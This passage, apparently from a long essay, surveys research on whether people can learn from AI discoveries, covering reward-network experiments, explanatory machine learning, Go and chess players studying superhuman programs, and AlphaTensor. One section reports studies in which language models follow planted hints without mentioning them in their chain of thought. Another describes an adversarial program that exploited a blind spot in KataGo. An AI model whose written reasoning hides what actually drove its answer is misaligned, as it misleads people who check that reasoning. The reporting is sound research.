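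The strategy was also very simple. It fits in one sentence: take the losses first, then collect the large rewards. The researchers wrote a crude version of it that always chose a −50 link when there was one, and they left out the roughly 9 per cent of networks on which this did worse than greed. A player who considered only rules that rank the five kinds of link in a fixed order would have 120 candidates, for which the formula asks for 156 examples. The learners watched four replays of ten moves each, so 40 moves. (The moves in a game are not independent random examples, so this is only a rough comparison.)

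### What made the strategy last

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery changes what people do in the long run only if it is hard for people to discover, since otherwise they would have found it anyway. It also has to be easy enough to pass on, and visibly better, so that people know whom to copy.

They also examined these conditions in a computer simulation, where simple agents could play randomly, cautiously or optimally and each generation learned from the one before. They varied how hard the optimal strategy was to discover and how reliably one agent could copy another. Machine agents were 1,000 times as likely as human agents to discover the strategy. The machines raised the scores of later generations only when the strategy was hard for humans to discover, feasible for machines to discover, and not too hard to copy. When agents copied someone at random instead of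 the best scorer, the machines made no lasting difference.

This suggests that the scoreboard was important to the experiment. Players could easily see who was doing well, and most of them picked a machine. Chemists and mathematicians, however, often have to decide what is worth learning before anyone knows how well it works.

The researchers had to tune the game to meet the conditions. In pilot versions, people found the simple strategies without help, while strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves were too complex to learn and pass on. In an earlier study, from 2022, people could imitate an AI's better but unintuitive solutions, but later learners did not adopt them, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* page. So the 9 populations out of 15 show that people can learn from a machine's results and keep what they learn, but not how often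 this will happen elsewhere, especially since a typical participant finished the whole study in under fourteen minutes.

Brinkmann and colleagues accept that machines can find some strategies that people cannot preserve. They give these a region in their diagram of possible discoveries and say that such strategies could lead people to rely on machines. For now they put AlphaFold in that region, because it has not given biologists new intuitions. Their claim is premise 2 restricted to one class of discoveries. The experiment is not evidence against it, and the pilot games that people could not learn are weak evidence for it.

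### Testing whether an explanation teaches

A machine that explained its discoveries might shrink that region, because an explanation reduces the number of candidate rules in the formula. For example, a player who hears "accept losses early" does not need to discover the idea from replays. But whether people can use an explanation is an empirical question.

In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed grading learning systems as weak, strong or ultra-strong. A weak system gets better at its task as it sees more data. A strong one also states explicitly what it has learned. An ultra-strong one can teach people what it has learned, so that they do better at the task than they would by studying the data alone. Programs reached the strong grade long ago. One was Meta-DENDRAL, which learned rules for interpreting the output of a mass spectrometer. King (2026), in *The Past and Future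 of AI Scientists*, counts it among the first important machine-learning systems. AlphaGo is much more powerful, but *Learning to Play* (2026) places it in the weak grade, along with most modern machine learning.

Michie's standard is close to the test of learning used here because it measures how well people perform afterwards, not how satisfied they are with the explanation.

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues first ran the test thirty years later, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). They used Metagol, a program that learns rules in formal logic from examples, and asked people to learn a relational concept, one that depends on how things are connected, as "grandparent" does. They found that people could not work out the concept from a set of examples, but applied it correctly once they had the program's definition. So some ideas are hard for people to learn from results alone but easy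 to use once explained. Withholding the explanation of such ideas does harm, which supports premise 2.

In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues gave people logic programs to understand. Longer programs were harder, and so were programs that used invented terms without meaningful names. When a machine forms a useful new concept, people may need someone to name it before they can use it, as mathematicians named the "natural slope" of a knot.

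Explanations can also make people perform worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues first tried to teach noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) to three groups and found no consistent effect, partly because most adults could already play. They then disguised it as the "Island Game", in which players take territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The nine territories correspond to the squares of the ordinary board, but few people would notice.

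A learning program worked out rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The rule for winning in two, for example, was to make two pairs at once while leaving the opponent with none. Participants chose moves in 15 positions, studied nine training examples, and then chose moves in 15 more positions. Everyone found out which training moves were right, and half also received the program's rules in words and pictures. The main comparison covered 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group, whose initial performance was middling.

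The explanations helped with positions that players could win in two moves. They made no difference to wins in one move, where there was little to explain, and people who received them did worse on wins in three. Ai and colleagues attribute this to a "cognitive window", meaning that an explanation helps only if it is short enough for people to absorb and takes less effort to apply than solving the problem from scratch. The full rule for winning in three moves had seven clauses. Judging by what people could write down afterwards, those recruited online absorbed about two clauses, and a small group of university students about four. People given all seven seem to have learned part of the rule and played worse as a result.

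The harm is better supported than the benefit. A difference as large as the benefit would arise by chance with probability 0.028, and one as large as the harm with probability 0.005. With three such comparisons, a strict correction would require a probability below about 0.017, which only the harm meets. The samples were small, with only nine students in the comparison, so the numbers of clauses are rough estimates. The result should still worry anyone who expects publishing more reasoning to solve the problem, because seven clauses about noughts and crosses were too much and OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof is far longer.

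People do master long proofs and complicated machines, but usually in stages. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested whether the order of the stages matters. They taught people with no programming background to sort objects by weight with a balance scale. One efficient way is to sort small groups and then merge them. The program needed three rules to describe this method if merging was already defined, and five if it was not. The researchers reasoned that people who already knew how to merge would also benefit, since a shorter description means fewer candidates to search and so, by the formula above, fewer examples.

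Participants who learned merging first sorted better than those who learned it second. Some of them also rediscovered the general strategy of dividing a problem into parts and combining the solutions, which nobody had explained to them. This is one of the few signs in these experiments that teaching people one idea can lead them to another. However, computer scientists have known this strategy for decades, and the researchers chose the steps that led participants to it.

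### Why explanations often fail

Experts wrote or adjusted the explanations in much of this work, which is slow and has to be repeated for every subject. Language models could take over the writing. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), a later paper with almost the same title as Muggleton's, tested a system in which one program learned logical rules and language models turned them into plain English. The system was meant to teach people to choose which questions to ask, the skill that saved the engineer so many examples. The researchers compared people who learned by themselves, people who had the automatic explanations, and people who had short explanations by experts. They concluded that the automatic explanations "do not yet suffice". Language models have improved a great deal since then, so this is weak evidence about what the newest ones could teach.

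Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that part of the difficulty is inherent. They distinguish understanding how a model sorts cases from understanding how the cases should be sorted. Most machine explanations come from the model alone, for instance as a list of the features that influenced its answer. Such a list can help people predict the model's next answer, but they need some knowledge of the subject to tell from it whether an answer is right. A doctor who hears that a model relied on a dark area in a prostate scan can judge that reason, because doctors associate darkness with tumours. Someone without that knowledge can only trust the model. In the researchers' experiments, people were more likely to agree with the model when they had no intuitions to draw on.

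This problem arises when a person has to judge a case with only the model's answer and its explanation. Discoveries seem especially prone to it because people have the fewest intuitions there, but scientists can often find out the truth in another way. The mathematicians who studied knots used their network only for a hint, and the theorem they proved does not depend on the network being right.

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, hope to make this kind of learning routine in science and engineering. They describe programs that search for the simplest equation that fits the data, and networks that compress their input into a few numbers. Such a network can reduce a video of a swinging pendulum to two quantities, the angle and how fast it is changing, which are the ones a physicist would choose. This works well for the pendulum because a short description exists. Vinuesa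 and colleagues think many complicated systems can be understood in simple steps, but they warn that explanations produced after the fact can give a false sense of understanding, especially when they imitate human reasoning.

### Whether a model's stated reasoning is its method

Language models now routinely produce explanations of this kind. Before it answers, a model often writes a "chain of thought", a text that reads like someone working through the problem. If this text recorded how the model reached its result, publishing it would reveal the method as well as the result.

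Researchers call such an account faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition quoted in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). A common test adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that favours one answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models often gave the answer suggested by the hint but never mentioned the hint in their reasoning. A reader would see a plausible argument for the answer and not know that the hint had produced it. The same paper cites a 2026 finding that models can keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

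*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the failure as a shortcut, in which the question leads directly to the answer and the written reasoning has little to do with it. When the reasoning is faithful, the question shapes it and it determines the answer. Researchers test for the shortcut by cutting the reasoning short, rewording it or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the answer changes. If it does not, the model probably was not relying on what it wrote. *Position* (2026) instead tests explanations by changing the factor that the model called decisive and checking whether its answer changes as its explanation implies.

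Some evidence is more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier study which found that models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than models without that training. That study used only one kind of hint and one multiple-choice test. Work from 2025 also suggests that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model cannot solve the problem without it. This may well be true of a long proof, which is much harder to produce without intermediate steps than the answer to a quiz question. If so, the written reasoning behind real discoveries may be more trustworthy than the hint experiments suggest. Few of those experiments used problems as hard as the ones the new mathematical systems solve, so this remains a guess.

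An unfaithful account can still be a good explanation of the result, since a student can learn from a valid proof however the model produced it. But it can mislead people who want to learn the model's method. If a model's account describes looking for a symmetry, but the model actually drew on a similar problem in its training data, students who practise looking for symmetries are copying something the model did not do. The practice might still help them, since looking for symmetries is often useful in mathematics, but the model's success would not be evidence that it does.

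Outsiders have particular trouble judging this. OpenAI shortened the few reasoning summaries it released, so even a faithful original may have lost steps. Researchers would also have to run the model to cut its reasoning short, plant a hint or change a decisive factor, and only OpenAI can run it. Michie's test would still be possible without access to the model. Someone could give the summaries to one group of mathematicians and only the finished proofs to another, and see which group did better on new problems.

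## What Go and chess players learned from superhuman programs

The experience of professional Go players offers a large, unplanned comparison between seeing only a program's results and seeing more. For a year and a half after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, they could see little besides its moves. Then they got a similar program that they could query at home.

DeepMind published many of AlphaGo's games but never released the program, so players could only guess what it would have done if its opponent had replied differently. In October 2017 the company described in *Nature* how a stronger successor, AlphaGo Zero, had learned Go entirely by playing against itself. That same month the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero, a free program that followed the published description, and volunteers lent their computers to train it. For any position a player entered, Leela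 Zero listed candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each one, and the sequence of play it predicted would follow.

### How much closer professionals came to the program

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used these two events to study what the players learned. They collected 1,357,523 moves from matches between Korean professionals, played from January 2014 to March 2020, and had Leela Zero choose its own move in each of the same positions. For every move they calculated a "Human-AI Gap":

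gap = V(position after the program's move) − V(position after the player's move)

V is Leela Zero's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If the program's move would give the player a 55 per cent chance and the player's own move gives 51 per cent, the gap is 4 percentage points. If they choose the same move, the gap is zero. The average gap was 3.52 points and the median was 1.68, because some bad mistakes pull the average up. The researchers needed this measure because professionals mostly play each other, so their overall win rate would stay at about 50 per cent even if they all improved together.

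The gap hardly changed after AlphaGo's victory. It fell markedly after the release of Leela Zero.

Other things may have changed in Go at about the same time, so Shin and colleagues looked for players who could not study with the new programs. South Korea requires men to serve 18 to 24 months in the military before they turn 29. Players in service spend most of their time on base, play in a tournament at most once a month, and have neither the time nor a powerful enough computer to study with Leela Zero. Among players outside the military, the gap was significantly smaller in most months after Leela Zero's release. Among those in service, it stayed roughly flat and differed significantly only in April 2018.

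Soldiers practise less than other professionals, but they did in 2015 too, so this does not explain why only the players outside the military improved after 2017. The small number of matches is a bigger problem, because a modest improvement could easily go undetected when each player in a group has at most one tournament a month.

The monthly comparison covers only each player's first 50 moves, a limit Shin and colleagues chose after seeing that the improvement was concentrated there. From the 51st move to the 140th, the gap was about the same after Leela Zero as it had been before AlphaGo. The comparison is good evidence that professionals learned something, but it exaggerates how much better they became over a whole game. The researchers suggest that mid-game positions may be too complicated, and vary too much between games, for players to learn much from studying them.

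Leela Zero was also used both to teach players and to judge their play, so a player who picked up its habits, including any bad ones, would seem to improve. Later work with a different program found a similar change, which lessens this worry, although programs that learn by playing themselves may well share some habits.

### Whether seeing the reasoning made the difference

Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from the program's reasoning and not from its actions. If they are right, Go supports premise 2, because experts who had strong reasons to study AlphaGo's moves learned almost nothing from them and improved only when they could see part of the method.

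But Leela Zero also gave players far more practice. The collection of AlphaGo's landmark games against professionals in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) has only 70 games. Someone with Leela Zero could generate that many in a few days. They could also find every serious mistake in yesterday's match by looking for moves where the estimated chance of winning dropped. They could then practise similar positions until better moves came naturally. None of this requires following the program's reasoning, just as people can learn to recognise a face without being able to describe it. On this reading, AlphaGo's moves taught little because there were too few of them, and premise 2 is wrong about experts, who can learn from results if they see enough of them.

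Players can also get reasons and practice together by testing the program's recommendations. Suppose the program recommends a move that seems to lose to an obvious reply. The player enters the reply, and the program shows a sequence that defeats it, but only because of one nearby stone. Next time, the player knows to look for that stone. Like the engineer testing an alloy, the player has the advantage of choosing their own questions.

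The Korean data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because players outside the military got the candidate moves, win rates, continuations and quick feedback together, while players in military service had none of them. An experiment could test the explanations separately by giving some players only the win rates and others only the continuations, for the same number of hours.

The timing is uncertain too. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has affected elite players, summarises a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of professionals' moves was fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning appeared in early 2017, months before Leela Zero's release in October. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. This fits the idea that players needed a program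 they could use themselves, but it fits less well with Leela Zero being the turning point, especially since Leela Zero started by playing at random and needed months of training to become strong.

The word "reasoning" also overstates what these programs display. A continuation shows the moves the program predicts, and a win rate shows how highly it rates one move over another, but neither explains why a position is good. The win rate comes from a neural network as opaque as AlphaGo's. Professionals had to form any verbal explanations themselves, and they could do so because they already knew a great deal about Go, whereas a beginner would see mostly numbers.

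*AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that models can now justify their actions in English, and suggests this could speed up human learning. It might, particularly for weaker players who cannot interpret a line of moves. But a line of moves has an advantage over a written justification, because the player can test it by trying a different reply.

### Copying and inventing

A player who had memorised the program's favourite openings would also have a smaller gap. Two of the same researchers returned to this problem in 2023 with a much longer record of games. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues used KataGo, another open program, to judge more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They examined the first 60 moves of each game, counting both players' moves.

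The quality of professional Go players' moves had changed comparatively little in 66 years, then rose sharply once superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017. The rise is an average over all professionals, so it does not mean an ordinary professional would now beat the champions of 2015.

For each game, the researchers also found the first move at which the sequence of play differed from every earlier recorded game. After the programs arrived, players began to depart from known sequences earlier, even though such departures should come later as the records grow.

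These novel moves also improved. Before superhuman programs, a novel move reduced a player's chance of winning by about 0.61 percentage points more than a familiar move at the same stage of the game. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel ones by about 1.11, so the gap between them fell to less than a tenth of a point. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so saving 0.6 points on each adds up to about 18 points in the chance of winning.

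Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether memorisation could explain these results. When they removed the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 per cent of the total, the remaining moves still showed a similar improvement. So did moves that players made just after an opponent had departed from the program's recommendation, when a memorised sequence would no longer apply. The rise in novelty also remained after the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, dating them just before the superhuman programs arrived so that a sequence copied from one of those games would no longer count as new.

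These tests do not fully rule out memorisation. A player could have memorised the program's second choice, which may be nearly as good as its first, and the tests would count that as differing from the program's move. The improvement between moves 21 and 50 is more convincing evidence of learning, because 99 per cent of games have left all known sequences by move 21. A player might still recognise a pattern in one corner of an otherwise new board, but would have to judge whether it suits the rest of the board. Someone who does that well without the program meets the test of learning described at the start.

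It is harder to show that the novelty caused the improvement. Both appeared at about the same time, and players may have become bolder because they were better prepared. Shin and colleagues leave the question open.

Other studies found that professionals' play has also become more alike. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites a study in which a program similar to AlphaGo Zero replayed 300 years of human games. The program's choices matched the players' moves more often in later games, with a steep rise from 2017, when such a program became available to the public. Cerioli and colleagues cite work showing that play has converged on fewer patterns, and a study in which professional openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then settled down.

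Novelty and sameness can both increase if the studies count different things. A Go board has four corners, and players often use standard sequences in them. If everyone chose from the same ten sequences for each corner, there would still be 10,000 combinations, and more if the order of play counts. A game could easily be new as a whole even if the sequence in every corner was common. The dates may also explain part of the difference, since the novelty data end in 2021 and openings may have become more alike since then.

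Players could copy local patterns without changing how they handle the whole board. Cerioli and colleagues tried to measure whole-board play with a quantity they call tension, which is high when the fates of many groups of stones depend on one another. They had KataGo predict who would control each point, added stones at random, and recorded which groups and disputed areas the added stones affected together. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension rose towards the level found in games between strong programs. Ordinary improvement does not obviously explain this rise, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger.

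The paper's title is stronger than this evidence supports. The rise began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues connect it with early programs such as Crazy Stone, but these were much weaker than professionals, who had little reason to imitate them. Something else must have contributed, so programs may not explain all of the later rise either. The same study found that professionals make more errors as fights accumulate in the middle of a game, while programs do not seem to. People may be playing more complicated positions than they used to without having learned to handle them the way programs do.

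According to *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found that younger professionals improved considerably more than older ones. The younger players may have had less to unlearn, or may have used the programs more.

The programs remain far ahead of human players. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* compares players by Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two ratings gives each side's chance of winning. No human has passed 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Taken literally, that gap means the best human would win about one game in 1,600, though the estimate is rough because programs at that level can only earn ratings by playing other programs. The paper also describes superhuman programs as ubiquitous in serious study, where players use them to learn and to review games. Professionals have learned enough to play better and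 more original games on their own, but they still use the programs to check whether a new idea is sound.

### A tactic that beats the programs

People have learned one machine discovery well enough to beat superhuman programs with it. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to find weaknesses in KataGo. Amateurs could beat this program, but it won most of its games against KataGo by letting KataGo form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones.

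One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied the tactic and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo in early 2023. The tactic was designed to beat KataGo, but people could also use it to beat other strong programs, including Leela Zero.

Nobody had to understand the attacking program's neural network to do this. The researchers could watch its games and describe the plan in a sentence, and anyone who tried it could see whether it worked. The winning strategy in Brinkmann and colleagues' game of reward networks was also unlikely to occur to people, easy to pass on and visibly successful. But knowing how to trap KataGo does not help much against a human opponent, who would notice the trap, and it does not teach anyone to find the next weakness in a program.

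The tactic also shows a risk of using programs to judge play. KataGo, which rated the moves in Shin and colleagues' records, can give a high chance of winning to the side that is losing. Large surrounded rings are rare in professional games, so this probably had little effect on their results, but agreeing with a strong program is not quite the same as playing well.

### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

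Go players had to work out for themselves what to learn from the programs. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to select the lessons automatically. They searched inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, for ideas that human players lacked, then tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

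AlphaZero's neural network processes a chess position in layers, each of which turns it into a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these activations, which they represented by a vector with one weight for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. For example, if a position has the activations (2, 5, 1) and the vector is (0, 1, 0), the score is 5.

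To find candidate concepts without deciding in advance what they should be, the researchers used the tree of possible continuations that AlphaZero explores before it moves. They compared the line of play it preferred with lines it had rated lower, and looked for a vector that gave every step of the preferred line a higher score than the corresponding step of the worse ones. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the comparison. Many vectors can meet these conditions, so they chose the one with the smallest total weight, counting negative weights as positive. This tends to set most of the weights to zero and leave only the activations that matter.

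Most of the concepts found this way were useless for teaching. Some were already familiar to chess players, and others applied to only one position. To filter them, the researchers tested whether a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero, could learn each one. They used a version that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

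The researchers then filtered for novelty. They fed positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games into the network, and tried to reconstruct each concept vector from the activations that each set produced. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in every 100 candidates survived both filters.

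A search limited to concepts that already have names would probably have missed some of these. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones.

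One concept that Schut and colleagues taught is hard to describe even with examples. In one position, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so this apparent waste of time allowed White to give up its queen, worth 9 points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, together worth 6, and still stand better. Without the pawn's advance, the sacrifice would have lost the game. In another position with the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared to open lines near its own king. The researchers admit that it is not clear exactly what the two plans have in common.

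### What the grandmasters learned

The grandmasters first tried to solve four puzzles for each concept. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, with the continuations it had calculated, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
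| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gave the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44 per cent, which matches 7 out of 16. Overall, the four grandmasters solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and 47 per cent afterwards.

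This is encouraging, since some of the best players in the world seem to have learned from examples with no explanation in words. But the total gain was only 11 puzzles. The grandmasters did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. If the examples had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would arise by chance about 11 per cent of the time. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept is statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. But their own counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they report. They call the result a proof of concept, which seems a fair description.

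The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last sets at random, but each set had only four puzzles per concept, so one set could easily have been harder than the other. The grandmaster who began with zero gained the most, but people with unusually low first scores often do better the next time without learning anything.

The grandmaster study most needed a control group, in which a few grandmasters spent the same time studying ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games before taking the final test. Schut and colleagues made this comparison for the machine student, which learned much more from the selected examples than from random positions. Without a control group of grandmasters, nobody can tell whether the players learned particular concepts or just got used to looking for strange moves. The researchers raise the second possibility, but think players at this level are less prone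 to it because they already look for moves that are not obvious. Even a general habit of considering strange moves might be worth having, though it would help more in a set of puzzles where the natural move is often wrong than in a real game.

The scoring also measured agreement with AlphaZero. A grandmaster who chose a different move got no credit, even if the move was nearly as good. According to the 2023 version, some grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but did not play it. This counted as a failure, although it may show partial learning. It would be better to measure how much each move changed the chance of winning, as the Go studies did, or whether the grandmasters later used these ideas in their own games.

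The filters limit what the result can show about premise 2. Schut and colleagues taught only concepts that another machine had already learned from examples, and their students were among the people most likely to understand them. Their success shows that humans can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas, but leaves open what share they can learn and whether a good club player could learn any.

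The grandmasters also could not have prepared these lessons themselves, because finding the concepts required access to AlphaZero's activations and its search, and DeepMind has not released the program's code or its games. Chess players can use Leela Chess Zero, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero that still competes with the best programs. Schut and colleagues think their method could form a framework for finding concepts in other systems, but they tested it only on AlphaZero.

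## Testing and extending a result whose origin is unexplained

Go players can test a program's move by trying out replies to it, even if they don't know how the program chose it. If premise 3 is true, such tests are unusual, because people who lack the method cannot check, repair or extend a result without the machine. Scientists worked with ideas of obscure origin long before computers, because people often cannot say where their own ideas come from.

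### Finding an idea and justifying it

In 1890 the German chemist August Kekulé told an audience that he had thought of the structure of benzene while dozing by the fire, when a dream of a snake seizing its own tail gave him the idea that benzene's six carbon atoms form a ring. Chemists could test this idea without being able to inspect or repeat the dream. If the ring's six positions are equivalent, replacing one of benzene's hydrogen atoms with a bromine atom should always give the same compound, and replacing two should give three compounds, which differ in how far apart the bromine atoms are. Chemists found exactly these numbers. Kekulé's first version of the ring, with single and double bonds alternating in fixed places, wrongly predicted a fourth compound with two bromine atoms, so he revised it in 1872.

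The philosopher Carl Hempel used Kekulé's story in a 1966 textbook to argue that scientists may reach a hypothesis in any way they like, as long as they test it afterwards. Hans Reichenbach had supplied the usual terms in 1938. In the "context of discovery" someone thinks of an idea, and in the "context of justification" people assess the reasons for believing it. Karl Popper made much the same distinction and left the study of discovery to psychologists. Mizrahi, in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, adds that logic textbooks call it the genetic fallacy to treat an idea's origin as proof that it is true or false. He also reports a suggestion that Reichenbach had a personal reason to insist on the point, since he had fled Nazi Germany, where people were dismissing scientific ideas because Jews had proposed them.

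On this view, a neural network's suggestion has the same status as Kekulé's dream, and premise 3 is wrong about checking whenever people have their own way to test the suggestion. The distinction does not help with premise 2. Hempel and Popper could set aside the question of how discoveries are made because they wanted to know what makes a theory credible, but someone who hopes to make the next discovery needs an answer to it.

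### Using an opaque network as a source of hypotheses

The philosopher Eamon Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies the distinction to neural networks, replying to philosophers who had argued that scientists cannot justify what they learn from a network if they cannot follow its reasoning. Duede argues that this depends on how scientists use the output. Scientists who present it as a finding need reasons to believe it, and the relevant reasons are hidden in the network. But if they take the output as a hint about where to look, and then establish their conclusion by other means, the network's opacity does not affect whether the conclusion is justified.

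His first example is the work on knots described earlier, in which a network predicted a knot's signature from geometric measurements. The network was right for 78 per cent of knots that were not in its training data, whereas guessing would have been right for about 25 per cent, which suggested that the signature and the geometry were connected. The mathematicians then calculated how sensitive the network's error was to each measurement. It was most sensitive to three: the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ, the "meridional translation", and a number λ, the "longitudinal translation". Together these describe the shape of a thin tube around the knot.

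The natural slope is the real part of λ/μ. The mathematicians tested their first conjecture about it by constructing awkward cases, found knots that broke it, and revised it into the theorem that they proved:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)^(−3)

Here c is a constant, σ(K) is the signature of the knot K, and vol(K) is the volume of the space around it (measured in a curved geometry). The quantity inj(K) is small when that space contains a very short loop. So twice the signature must be close to the slope unless the volume is large or there is a short loop. Halving inj(K) makes the permitted difference eight times as large.

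Other mathematicians can check the proof without the network, and humans also repaired the first conjecture. The theorem is more informative than the network's predictions because it specifies the conditions under which the pattern may weaken.

Duede considers the objection that the network was not really opaque, since the mathematicians looked at which inputs it relied on. He answers that the inputs were never hidden, and that trying different combinations of measurements would have picked out the same three, only more slowly. This is a good answer for his purposes, but it assumes that the mathematicians could train their own networks, which they could because they had the data.

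The second example concerns aftershocks. Seismologists have good formulas for the size of the largest aftershock and for how quickly aftershocks die away, but are much worse at predicting where aftershocks will strike. In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues divided the ground into small blocks and trained a network to predict which blocks would have an aftershock in the year after a large earthquake. A method's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen block that had an aftershock as more likely to have one than a randomly chosen block that did not. Guessing scores 0.5, the best existing theory scored 0.583, and the network scored 0.85.

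The researchers then compared the network's predictions with the theory's and found them largely unrelated near the main shock, which suggested that the theory was missing something. They searched known physical quantities for any that matched the network's predictions and found three that seismologists had not thought relevant. One was the largest change in shear stress, the kind of stress that makes rock slide. Another was the von Mises yield criterion, which engineers use to predict when metal will bend permanently. The third came from the components of the change in stress. Together they accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Seismologists can calculate all three without the network and test them on the next earthquake.

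Duede's view that this case has "profound implications" for the theory of earthquakes now seems too generous. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed that a simple formula, based on how far the fault had slipped and how far away each block was, did as well as the network, which has more than 13,000 adjustable numbers. If slip and distance are enough, the network's high score is weak evidence that the three stress quantities reveal new physics. The case still supports Duede's main point, since Mignan and Broccardo could test and correct the claim without understanding the network.

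### Where the argument stops

Duede's argument does not cover cases in which the output is itself the evidence. If a hospital treats a patient for cancer on a network's diagnosis, without a biopsy, it is using the diagnosis as evidence rather than as a hint. Duede names the prediction of protein structures as another such case. He thinks people in these cases would usually need to know the network's logic to justify what they believe.

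Mizrahi turns this into a rule that, at least until networks become explainable, scientists may use opaque systems to generate ideas but not to justify them, and "the computer said so" should never count as a reason. The rule is too strict. If a program has been right in 95 out of 100 blind tests on similar cases, its answer to the next case is evidence, much as a reading from a well-tested instrument is. Duede accepts that a good record gives some support, though less than most sciences require. The strength of that support depends mainly on whether the new case resembles the ones in the tests, which is hard to judge without knowing what the network responds to.

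So premise 3 looks strongest where people have only the program's record to rely on, and weakest where they can reach the conclusion another way. The difference shows in what people were able to do with particular results.

### AlphaTensor's multiplication schemes

In October 2022 DeepMind announced AlphaTensor, an earlier system than AlphaEvolve for finding ways to multiply matrices. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the problem into a single-player game in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*. A three-dimensional grid of zeros and ones records which products of entries contribute to which entry of the answer. On each move the player picks one multiplication and subtracts its contribution from the grid. Once every number in the grid is zero, the chosen multiplications together give the right answer. The player aims to do this in as few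 moves as possible. Most sizes of matrix allow more than a trillion possible moves at each turn, so AlphaTensor used a neural network to decide which ones to explore.

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices with 47 multiplications, where applying Strassen's method twice takes 49. For five-by-five matrices, it reduced the record from 98 to 96. Both schemes work only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0.

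Such a scheme is correct if its coefficients satisfy the Brent equations, a fixed list of 5^6 = 15,625 equations for five-by-five matrices. An ordinary computer can check them almost at once, and if they hold, the scheme works for every pair of matrices of that size. Few fields have a test this quick and complete, though machine-checked proofs in mathematics come close.

Within the month, two mathematicians outside DeepMind, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, extended AlphaTensor's result. They published a scheme for multiplying five-by-five matrices with 95 multiplications in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022). Two months later, they explained their method in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022).

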